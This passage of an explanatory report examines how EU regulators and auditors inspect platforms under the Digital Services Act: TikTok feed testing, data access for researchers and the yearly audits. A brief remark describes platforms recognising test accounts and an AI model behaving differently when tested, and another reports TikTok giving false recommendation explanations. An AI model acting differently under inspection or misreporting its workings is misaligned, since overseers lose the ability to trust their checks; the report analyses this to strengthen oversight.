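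This result complicates the Commission's claim that viewing time generally overrides the "not interested" button. The accounts that pressed the button had watched each cooking video first, and it still had a strong effect. But the effect was often temporary. When accounts that had skipped a topic started watching it again, the topic returned strongly in 11 of 15 runs. This also happened after accounts pressed "not interested", but less often. The published evidence therefore supports the Commission's statement that the button stops working after a while, at least for people who later go back to watching. It gives less support to the claim about viewing time, though the Commission may have better evidence for that, since it tested more sensitive themes and had TikTok's internal data.

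A relapse may not always be a fault, either. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want to see them, but a person recovering from an eating disorder may watch one dieting video on impulse and not want the next twenty. The account behaves the same way in both cases, so deciding whether the safeguard failed requires a judgment about the theme, which may be why the Commission brought in psychiatrists.

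The closest published test for mental health videos is in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026). It ran 30 simulated accounts from US internet addresses in the first week of January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for help with depression. After that, the accounts either watched mental health videos for longer, avoided them, or watched every video for about seven seconds.

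Such videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them, 11–13% for accounts that avoided them and 16–20% for neutral accounts. Accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos but still saw potentially harmful ones. The paper concludes that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. This is plausible, but all 30 accounts made such a search, so the test cannot show how much of this material a new user would have received without one.

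### Why the results can mislead

Labeling is one source of error. Jamie and colleagues compared their software's labels for potentially harmful videos with a person's. The software scored 64.5% on a measure that combines missed videos and false alarms, where 100% is perfect. Such errors matter a lot if a regulator wants to state exactly how much harmful material a user receives, but less for comparisons between accounts, provided the software makes similar mistakes for each. On an easier task, Kaplan and colleagues' software got over 94% of labels right, although it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos.

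Using software to label videos makes testing cheap. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes a test in France, Italy and Sweden with accounts posing as people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40. The AI models cost about $49 to use, which a small national regulator could afford every week.

But results can go out of date quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) describe trying to repeat earlier tests in early 2025. This took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok's website had changed. They found that watch time affected recommendations most, whereas an influential study more than three years earlier had found that following an account did. The same experiment could also lead to completely different conclusions, depending on how they measured personalization.

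The researchers used EU privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their simulated users. They found that in some of the tests, the recommender may not have used the accounts' likes and follows at all. The "follow" button on TikTok's website did not seem to work properly even for ordinary accounts. Without the data from TikTok, the researchers could have concluded that likes and follows have little influence on the feed, when the system might never have received them.

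Simulated users also behave more consistently than people. Hardly anyone watches every sad video to the end and skips all the others. A scripted account can show how the feed responds to a pattern of behavior, but not how many real users behave that way. Because no person is watching, the test also measures only exposure to the videos, not harm to mental health.

### Whether the Commission needed the algorithm

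One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", according to Martin. This is believable for the breach the Commission alleges, because investigators can judge TikTok's risk assessment mostly by reading its reports, and can see in the feed whether a safeguard reduces repetition. They might confirm from the code that the system uses viewing time, but they could not tell from the code alone how often a 15-year-old receives a tenth dieting video in a row. That also depends on what the system has learned from users and which videos are available.

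The Commission also had TikTok's internal documents and data, so the statement does not mean that outside testing was enough by itself. Investigators could have learned from this material which measures TikTok had considered, what its own experiments had found and how real users behaved. Outsiders cannot tell which parts of the case depend on that material.

Not examining the algorithm also carries some risk. TikTok says the findings distort its "architecture", so it may well argue that the Commission has misunderstood how the feed works, and it would know details that the Commission chose not to examine. The Commission could still use its Article 72 powers to demand an explanation of the algorithm before making a decision.

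Outside testing works well when the behavior is common, visible in what the system produces and something that the tester can trigger. Repetitive recommendations meet all three conditions. Rare behavior is much harder to catch. Suppose a feed did something dangerous once in every 100,000 recommendations. A test of 20,000 recommendations would miss it about 82% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.82$$

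The median TikTok user watches around 90 videos a day, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). If just ten million people each watched that many, the dangerous event, at a rate of one in 100,000 videos, would happen about 9,000 times a day. A test of that size that found no such event would be very weak evidence that it never happened.

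A behavior can also be common but affect only certain users. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group, about 10% of users, that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned test accounts to such a group at random, there would be a 35% chance that none of ten accounts was in it. With 30 accounts the chance falls to 4%, but the tester would see only a few odd feeds and couldn't tell why they differed. Requesting TikTok's list of current experiments would provide the explanation.

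Outside tests are least reliable when a company can recognize them. A platform might notice accounts that scroll at regular intervals or connect from a known data center, and give them a more varied feed. It might also block or ignore them through ordinary bot controls, without intending to deceive anyone. The best check is to compare the test accounts' feeds with the platform's records for real users who behaved similarly, which requires inside access. An inspector of AI models would need similar checks if a model behaved differently when tested.

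Inside access would also help the Commission check whether TikTok had carried out its proposed remedy. If TikTok agreed to stop using viewing time, a tester could see whether watching a video for longer still changed the feed. If it did, TikTok might still be using viewing time, or it might be using something closely related, such as whether a user replays a video. The tester could try to tell which by using many more accounts, but checking the system's list of inputs would be quicker and more certain.

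### Secret methods and TikTok's right to reply

The Commission has a good reason for hiding its test methods. If TikTok knew which accounts belonged to investigators, or how to recognize new ones, it could improve those accounts' feeds without changing anyone else's.

But TikTok also needs to be able to challenge the tests. Under Article 79 of the DSA, the Commission can base a decision only on objections that the company has been able to comment on. It is not publicly known whether the part of the file open to TikTok includes the full test methods. A summary of the results would not be enough because, as Mosnar and colleagues found, a different measure can reverse a conclusion. TikTok needs to know how the accounts behaved, who labeled the videos, what counted as harmful repetition and how many runs the Commission left out.

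Most of this information is safe to share. The main things to protect are the identities of accounts still in use, the techniques that make them look like ordinary users, and the timing and themes of future tests. Jamie and colleagues made a similar compromise for a different reason. They described their design and published their error rates but withheld the automation scripts because someone could use them to reproduce harmful feeds.

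For the more sensitive details, the Commission could let TikTok's outside lawyers and technical experts inspect the methods under a duty of confidentiality, or ask an independent laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests. Both options would give TikTok some clues about future investigations. That seems acceptable because TikTok could be fined 6% of its worldwide turnover, and a finding based on tests nobody else could examine would be vulnerable in court.

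The public has less right to the details while the case is open, but it currently has almost no information. Academic tests are broadly consistent with the Commission's findings, though they are not all independent of each other. Kaplan and a co-author also helped with the automated tests for Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025).

Secrecy also makes the Commission's remedy harder to follow. The Commission wants TikTok to test the feed regularly, but TikTok cannot know whether it has passed without knowing how much repetition is too much. The Commission could publish that limit and how it counts similar videos, while keeping the accounts and themes of its next test secret. TikTok would then have to reduce repetition across the feed, because it would not know which accounts and themes the Commission would test.

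## Data access: orders to platforms and the rules for outside researchers

The Commission has been far more successful at getting data from platforms than outside researchers have been, who have to apply for it under Article 40 of the DSA. By mid-September 2026, nearly eleven months after researchers could first apply for non-public data, regulators had not approved any applications.

### The January 2025 demands on X

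On 17 January 2025 the Commission sent X three demands about its recommender system. According to CDE Almería's *Commission directs additional investigative measures to X*, X had to:

- produce internal documents on the system and any recent changes to it by 15 February;
- preserve internal documents on future changes to its design and operation until 31 December 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner;
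- give the Commission access to some of its commercial APIs, the interfaces through which software can fetch posts and other data directly.

Some European politicians had accused Elon Musk, X's owner, of meddling in elections, for example by streaming a conversation with the leader of the German party AfD. The Commission accepted that Musk was free to hold such conversations, but it was assessing whether X's algorithms promoted a single narrative and hid other views, according to the Oman Observer's *EU steps up probe into Musk's X, days ahead of Trump inauguration*.

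Access to the APIs let the Commission check X's internal documents. The documents describe how X's engineers meant the feed to work, while the APIs let officials study how X moderated content and which accounts went viral. If the documents described a system that treated all accounts alike, but one politician's posts spread much further than similar posts by others, investigators would know to ask why. The API data alone could not explain the difference, because posts from popular accounts also spread further for ordinary reasons.

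### Preserving a system that keeps changing

Suppose a platform changes its recommender every week, and in October an investigator wants to know how the feed worked before a February election. The system has since gone through about 35 versions. Outside tests would show only how the October version works, so the investigator depends on the company's records, which engineers may have deleted for innocent reasons such as saving storage space.

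A preservation order makes it illegal for a company to delete the records the order covers. The regulator has to issue it early, because it cannot restore records the company has already deleted. The order also takes little work for the regulator, which can wait to read the records until it knows which weeks matter.

But the order to X covered documents and information about changes, which may not include a working copy of each version. To rerun the February feed, investigators would need the code, the trained model and the user data from that time. A note that engineers had "increased the weight of replies" would give only a rough idea of the effect on users. An order also cannot preserve a record nobody made, and it has to be extended if the investigation outlasts it, as the X investigation did. For a system that changes often, an inspector would probably do better to require regular snapshots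 as well.

### The Grok proceedings

The December 2025 fine concerned X's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, so it did not settle the questions about X's recommender. According to Peers, the January 2026 proceedings over Grok, X's AI chatbot, concern "nudification", the use of AI to make sexualized images of real people. Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* reports that the Commission wanted to find out whether X had treated the rights of Europeans, including women and children, as "collateral damage of its service".

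When it opened the Grok case, the Commission also widened its 2023 investigation to cover all systemic risks from X's recommender, including those from a newly announced switch to one based on Grok. Less than a year earlier, it had demanded documents about the recommender that X now planned to replace. Those documents could still help to prove a past breach and give investigators something to compare the new system with, but they would contain little about how the new system ranks posts.

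The Commission planned to collect more evidence through information requests, interviews or inspections. It also warned that it could impose interim measures if X did not make "meaningful adjustments".

### Public data under Article 40(12)

Article 40(12) gives researchers bulk access to data that anyone can already see, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, cannot make these requests for them, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

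Platforms therefore decide who may study them, at least at first, and their decisions vary widely. X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to a post on media scholar Axel Bruns's blog, Snurblog. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* reports that in the first year researchers also faced inconsistent application forms, stalling and poor data.

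The Commission's decision against X clarified several disputed points, although X is challenging it in court. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission held that charging for access unlawfully restricts research, particularly when researchers have no dedicated alternative. A platform cannot reject researchers just because they do not belong to an institution. It also cannot reject them for living outside the EU, as X had done, if their research concerns risks inside it.

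X has since promised to screen applications faster, provide the data free of charge and stop using its terms of service to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data (collecting it automatically from web pages). According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators found the changes partly adequate, but judged the auditing arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission nonetheless accepted the plan a month later, on 16 July 2026, after clarifying several points that X must consider. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit.

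The Commission has also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok breached the rules on researchers' access to data. TikTok's case suggests that approval rates are a poor measure of openness, because approved researchers may still receive bad data. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes TikTok's research API as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

Democracy Reporting International (2025), a campaign group, asked the Commission to review whether Meta's and TikTok's access conditions were proportionate. It also criticized LinkedIn for not specifying on its application form which API researchers would get. The group found just one public LinkedIn API built for regulatory compliance, and it gave users access only to their own data.

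### Applying for non-public data

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see, and here a national regulator decides who gets access. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Its examples of what researchers might request include:

- the posts that individual users saw and how they reacted;
- the data used to personalize recommendations;
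- records of changes to moderation systems;
- the results of A/B tests, in which a platform gives a new feature to some users and compares them with others.

Test results could have alerted researchers to something like the TikTok control group that went without protections against harmful repetition.

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's application portal opened. They wanted to study paid political content on the platform around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that they could not reliably get through TikTok's API, and for non-public data, including users' reports of content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

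Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure, that they need all of it for the period requested, and that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.

The team applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment was only advisory. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision, and TikTok's base is in Ireland. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused the application on five of the seven points.

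Some problems were basic, such as the team's failure to prove its members' status because it submitted documents that were not in one of the Irish regulator's official languages. The regulator also asked for more information on commercial independence, security, why the team needed the data and time frames it requested, and how it would publish its results without exposing personal information. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so less experienced applicants may well find it harder.

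Goanta and Iamnitchi took much of the blame because they had treated the application like one for a research grant. They now advise others to treat it as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also think a heavy burden of proof is appropriate for such sensitive data.

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and method of access. The platform can then object.

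| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Both | 40 working days |

These time limits add up to about 33 weeks, not counting any extension or court case. The regulator can shorten this by declining mediation. If mediation goes ahead, the platform has to pay for it, and if it fails, the regulator's decision stands.

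### The record so far

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained access by then. A Commission official said the process was improving after a difficult start, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

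Regulators had still not approved any applications four months later, when Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave a talk that Bruns (2026) summarizes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. They were examining applications very closely and going back to researchers several times before considering approval.

Applicants' inexperience explains some of the delay. Most of the work also falls on the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which has to decide every application about a platform based in Ireland, even those another country's regulator has already assessed. It asks EU researchers to apply through their own national regulator first, which may improve the applications it receives.

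Weller also said the catalogs in which platforms must list their available data are superficial. Researchers may request data that is not in a catalog, but they first have to guess that it exists. A Commission official can use a formal request for information to ask the company what data it has.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Platforms objected to the access rules, arguing that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it negligently. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. That seems a good answer for public posts, but less so for internal experiments, which companies presumably do not sell.

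Under Article 40, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a platform can ask for changes to a request only if it lacks the data or if handing it over would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it has to propose another way to meet the request.

Under the delegated act, a platform's commercial interests can change how researchers get the data but do not automatically justify refusing it. For example, if a platform objects that a log of changes to its spam filter would help spammers, the regulator has to consider whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it. The regulator might let researchers read the log only in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system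 that holds the data while they analyze it.

The operator of such a system must give each researcher a separate identity, limit their access to the approved data and log their activity. It must also provide enough computing power for the project, since a platform could otherwise nominally comply by offering a machine too slow to use. Platforms cannot restrict standard analytical tools or how researchers store data unless the regulator included those restrictions in its request.

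Applicants who want personal data must state their legal basis under EU privacy law for using it and show that they have assessed the risks. The regulator can consult the data protection authorities. Amazon argued in its challenge to designation, now on appeal, that researchers' access violated its own right to privacy. The General Court agreed that the rules interfered with that right but found the interference justified, partly because the law controls which researchers can get the data, as Peers explains.

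If these protections prevent researchers from sharing data, others will struggle to reproduce their results. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that the most sensitive work may need new forms of peer review. The rules also leave room for argument about what counts as "data". Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, and that platforms tend to limit it to anonymized totals and ready-made datasets. Under that reading, researchers who want to read internal guidelines, as Goanta and Iamnitchi did, could be denied access.

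### Checking what platforms disclose

Without non-public data, researchers have had to rely largely on what platforms publish. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) checked whether the figures in Instagram's first four DSA transparency reports were consistent. The first report gave a total of 76.3 million content removals, but its categories added up to only 4.9 million, leaving 94% unexplained. In the second report, the gap was 1.4 million out of 37 million, or about 4%.

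Much of the difference probably comes from spam. The first report gave no figure for it, while the second listed 29.6 million spam removals. The total also included "other violations", so the gap does not prove that Instagram miscounted, but a reader of the first report could not tell why Instagram had removed most of the content.

A much larger study, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), used the DSA Transparency Database, to which platforms must report their moderation decisions. It analyzed 1.58 billion decisions that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU reported between March and October 2024. It compared the periods before and after the European Parliament elections in June and found no meaningful change in moderation.

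The platforms may have done nothing special for the elections, or the database may be too crude to show what they did. The study had only the platforms' own reports, so it could not determine which. Even if those reports were consistent, they could all omit the same things. The French comparison of X's archive with advertisements that users had seen was a stronger test because it used evidence that X had not supplied. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data on what users saw, which would allow similar checks of moderation.

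### ChatGPT and access to AI models

According to ECAT's guide for researchers, Article 40 applies only to designated platforms and search engines (European Commission, 2025). It therefore gives researchers no general right to data about AI models. ChatGPT will be an exception once its duties as a designated search engine begin in January 2027. Weller noted that the Commission classified it as a search engine partly because the DSA has no category for very large AI services.

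Researchers will then be able to apply for non-public data about ChatGPT's systemic risks, which could include the results of tests that OpenAI ran before releasing a feature. They may be well prepared for this, because AI features were already among the main subjects of the first 49 applications. It is less clear whether they could examine the underlying model, because the law does not define "data". OpenAI could object on grounds of security or trade secrets, and a request for users' conversations would also have to pass the privacy checks. Researchers could not make such requests to a developer whose service is not designated, however capable its model, although the AI Office has separate powers to demand information from that developer.

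## The yearly independent audit: rules, method and three rounds of results

The auditors that platforms must hire under Article 37 of the DSA do not have to apply for data as outside researchers do, and they check every duty that applies to the platform. Formally, this makes the yearly audit the broadest inspection in the DSA. So far, auditors have found many late notices and missing translations but have reported little on whether recommender systems are safe.

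### Hiring the auditor

Because the platform chooses and pays its auditor, the law tries to limit their other business dealings. Under Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a firm cannot audit a platform if it has sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The firm must also promise not to sell the platform any such services for 12 months after the audit, and it cannot audit the platform for more than ten consecutive years.

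The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and leaves the platform to check that its auditor is independent and competent. A firm cannot do the audit if it has advised the platform on DSA compliance, developed the relevant software, or run even a one-off test of content moderation for the company's internal use. A firm that audits the company's accounts is still eligible, so it may have a much larger contract to protect than the DSA audit.

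Several firms can share an audit. Each must be independent, but only the group as a whole must have the necessary expertise, so an accounting firm can bring in specialists on recommender systems. The platform and the auditor must attach their contract to the audit report, which is how outsiders learned about some of the limits described below.

### Benchmarks, opinions and the follow-up report

Before the auditor tests anything, the platform describes its internal controls, the processes and checks it uses to stay compliant. It also hands over its "benchmarks", the standards by which it judges its own compliance. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, and Facebook's benchmark for this is 72 hours, as Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*.

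The auditor then chooses its tests and sets a materiality threshold, the amount of error beyond which it would change its verdict. For each duty it gives one of three opinions:

- positive, if the platform complied;
- positive with comments, if the platform complied but the auditor has remarks on the benchmark or suggests improvements;
- negative, if the platform did not comply.

For any of these, the auditor needs "reasonable assurance", which the rules define as a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor also gives the platform an overall opinion, which is negative if the opinion on any single duty is negative.

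Unless the report is fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do about each recommendation. The platform can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It must publish the audit report within three months of the end of the audit, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

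### YouTube's missing translations

Article 14(6) of the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish their terms and conditions in the official languages of every member state where they operate. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) shows how the accounting firm EY audited this duty at YouTube for the year to 31 May 2025:

1. EY set a threshold of 5%. A control had to work for at least 95% of the year, and errors could not exceed 5%.
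2. It identified 33 documents that counted as terms and checked whether each was available in all 24 official languages. It found that 23 documents were missing in two languages and one was missing in 16.
3. It gave a negative opinion.
4. It recommended that YouTube publish the missing versions by 28 February 2026.
5. Google replied that it had published the worst-affected document in all 24 languages in June 2025. It promised to "assess" the other 23 and to fix them "to the extent necessary and appropriate", possibly by updating its benchmarks.

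The error rate depends on whether one counts documents or their language versions. About 73% of the documents were missing in at least one language, but only 62 of the 792 language versions (7.8%) were missing. Both figures exceed the 5% threshold. If YouTube had translated 23 more versions, the second figure would have fallen below the threshold, while the first could have stayed above it.

Google's reply also shows that a company can respond to a negative opinion by changing the standard it set for itself. That would probably not help YouTube, because the law specifies which languages YouTube must use. A company has more room to do this where the law only requires it to act in a "timely" way.

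EY's audit of Google Play, for example, includes a positive opinion with comments. For about five months, some users could not report illegal e-books and audiobooks through the Play Store's Android app, but they could still use other apps and a web form. EY found that Google Play complied but recommended that it consider offering reporting through the Android app to everyone.

EY audited Google's five designated services against 352 obligations and gave 21 negative opinions. All five services therefore received a negative overall opinion, even though together they had met 94% of the obligations. Google objected that this "binary standard" doesn't show how well a service is doing, especially since it had already fixed 18 of the 21 problems. The complaint is reasonable, because one untranslated document affects the overall opinion as much as a failure to protect children. But Google's 94% figure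 has a similar flaw, because it counts every obligation equally.

### Audit risk

Auditors cannot check everything, so they begin by estimating the audit risk, the risk that they will reach the wrong opinion. The European Commission's rules divide it into three parts:

- Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service and the duty, before taking any controls into account.
- Control risk is the risk that the platform's own controls will not prevent or catch a problem.
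- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's tests will miss it.

The rules do not give a formula. In financial auditing, it is common to multiply the three:

$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

Suppose an auditor is checking whether a platform confirms every report of illegal content that it receives. The numbers here are invented. The auditor puts the inherent risk at 0.8, because reports arrive through several apps in many languages, and the control risk at 0.5. To keep the audit risk at 5%, it needs a detection risk of

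$$\frac{0.05}{0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.125$$

The auditor's tests can therefore have at most a one-in-eight chance of missing a failure (the detection risk). If the platform had no reliable controls, the control risk would be 1, and the auditor would have to test more to bring the detection risk down to one in sixteen.

Many platforms were close to that position in the first year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that auditors checked the results directly in 79.5% of the audit procedures, either instead of testing the controls or in addition to it.

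Even with a 5% audit risk, more than 5% of positive opinions can be wrong. In 1,000 audits like the one above, 400 platforms would have a failure that got past their controls, and the auditors would miss 50 of these failures. The other 600 platforms would be compliant. If the auditors never raised a false alarm, they would give 650 positive opinions, of which 50, or about 7.7%, would be wrong.

A more serious weakness of the formula is that it treats the three parts as independent. If a platform misunderstands the law, it will probably build controls that check for the wrong thing. An auditor who accepts the platform's interpretation will then test for the wrong thing too, and a larger sample will not correct the error.

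### How many samples are enough

As with rare recommendations on TikTok, the chance that $n$ random cases all look fine is $(1-p)^n$ if the platform gets a share $p$ of them wrong. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough clean samples to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|
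| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

With the detection risk of 12.5% from the earlier example, an auditor could rule out a 5% failure rate with 41 clean samples. Without reliable controls, the auditor would need 55. Both numbers are manageable, which helps explain the appeal of a 5% threshold.

But a platform that receives ten million reports of illegal content a year could mishandle almost 500,000 of them and stay within the 5% threshold. This may be tolerable if users merely fail to get a confirmation email, but not if the reports concern threats to someone's life. The rules let auditors set a threshold in qualitative terms, and EY's threshold at Google also covered any "other material qualitative variance". An auditor can therefore treat one grave failure as decisive, but it has to find that failure first. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000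 takes about 30,000 samples. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours to check a single duty.

The samples also have to represent the whole service. The rules require auditors to consider changes during the year, differences between groups such as minors, and how personalization divides users. Suppose 1% of reports are in Maltese. A random sample of 59 reports would have a 55% chance of including none in Maltese, so a platform could ignore every Maltese report without the auditor noticing. The usual solution is to draw a separate sample for each language, but 59 reports in each of 24 languages adds up to 1,416.

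It also matters when an auditor draws the sample. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, distinguish samples taken before a platform moderates its content from those taken afterwards. A sample of what users can still see may reveal illegal posts that moderators missed, but it contains nothing they wrongly removed. The paper recommends drawing samples for each specific risk and having people with legal knowledge assess them.

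### Three rounds of reports

The first reports appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Most of the platforms hired one of the "Big Four" accounting firms. Among the eight social media services, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to Holznagel. X was the only one of the eight to hire a firm outside the Big Four, FTI Consulting.

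The second round, published in late November and early December 2025, covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Two others, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published their reports by then.

The best overall count comes from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is one of the auditors, so it was partly summarizing its own work.

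| Round | Services counted | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | Overall opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 72% | 17% | 11% | 16 negative, 1 positive with comments, 2 without an opinion |
| 2025 | 23 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 19 negative, 1 positive with comments, 1 positive, 2 without an opinion |

The percentages refer to audit opinions on individual duties. They suggest real progress. Some improvement was likely, because in the first year many platforms lacked mature controls or had kept poor records, and a company can fix these problems once an auditor complains.

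But the two rounds are not strictly comparable. Four services were new in 2025, including Stripchat, which received only positive opinions. The percentages also leave out every duty on which an auditor issued a disclaimer of opinion, meaning it declined to give a verdict. In the first round, auditors also differed in how they treated duties that were impossible to test, such as working with dispute-settlement bodies that did not yet officially exist. Zalando's auditor issued disclaimers on these duties, while other auditors either excluded them or gave a positive opinion.

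Results also differ widely between duties. Every service received a positive opinion on having a contact point for the authorities. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, only 30% of opinions in 2025 were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative, while auditors reached no conclusion in 17%. The duties that matter most to a safety inspector are therefore among those least likely to receive a positive opinion without comments.

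Some results got worse. The share of negative opinions on promptly telling people the outcome of their reports of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%. No service received a negative opinion in 2024 for its handling of "trusted flaggers", the expert organizations whose reports platforms must deal with first, but 23% did in 2025. Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative opinion to having the largest share of them.

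Negative opinions on recommender systems disappeared, after making up 13% to 25% of opinions in the first round, depending on the requirement. However, the requirements are only to explain the main factors behind recommendations and to offer a feed that does not use profiling. A platform can meet both and still repeatedly show dieting videos to a vulnerable teenager, because the duties on systemic risk cover that problem. Auditors also noted that many platforms still did not explain how much weight each factor has.

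The third round was incomplete in early December 2026, and no comparable count of its opinions was available. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the round's clearest disagreement between a platform and an auditor. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI Consulting rejected that reasoning and, for the second year in a row, found that Pornhub did not comply with the duty to protect minors.

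The case is evidence that an auditor chosen and paid by a platform will sometimes tell it that a central business decision breaks the law, but that a negative opinion does not by itself make the platform change that decision.

ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox will join later rounds. Their first audited period begins in January 2027, and their auditors will have a year from then to complete the reports.

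### What independent reviews found

Holznagel read most of the first-round reports and used EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as the main examples. EY generally copied the text of the law as its criterion for each duty and added Meta's own definition of any vague term. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation".

Some of those definitions are lenient. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook first suspends a user after seven violations in a year, blocking them in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case where EY had called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

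The tests also seemed thin. EY wrote that it had "inspected a submission" and seen that a receipt followed when it tested whether Facebook confirms reports of illegal content. If EY checked only one report, it had a 95% chance of missing a failure that affects 5% of reports. This may be defensible, because auditors often test an automated control once on the assumption that software treats every case alike. That assumption is reasonable for a confirmation email, but not for a recommender system, which is designed to treat users differently.

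EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and found that the main factors matched YouTube's public description. But EY stated in its report that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn, and Holznagel calls these disclaimers a "white flag".

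Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered recommender transparency, advertising to minors based on profiling, and advertising based on sensitive personal data. They found that auditors used inconsistent methods for the same legal requirements and often lacked technical depth. Since EY audited three of the four platforms and KPMG the other, this is largely a comparison of two firms in their first year of these audits.

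They attribute this to the methods the auditors had borrowed from accounting. Seventeen of the 19 first-round audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking non-financial information. Under it, auditors inspect records, watch procedures, question staff, get confirmation from third parties and repeat some of the company's own checks. These methods work well for a payment system that operates the same way every day. A recommender system keeps changing as it learns from users, so checking it on one day may reveal little about how it will behave the next month.

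The paper also cites research on what an auditor can miss by trusting a company's account of its system. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for recommending 34% of the videos shown to certain test accounts, though none of those accounts had ever posted a comment. An auditor could confirm that TikTok displays clear explanations in the right place without discovering that many are false.

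### The auditors' reply

Auditors can answer that the law gives them no standard to apply. KPMG attributes the many comments on risk assessments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the relevant articles and sees a need for more guidance. In its analysis of the first round, it also complained that many platforms had supplied benchmarks too ambiguous to test. A firm that defined "effective" itself might apply a different standard from its competitors, and a client that received a negative opinion would have grounds to object.

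The Commission's audit rules partly support this reply, because they require auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that the final version removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for management's, a change many auditors and platforms had requested. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor doubts the benchmark, the rules point to a positive opinion with comments.

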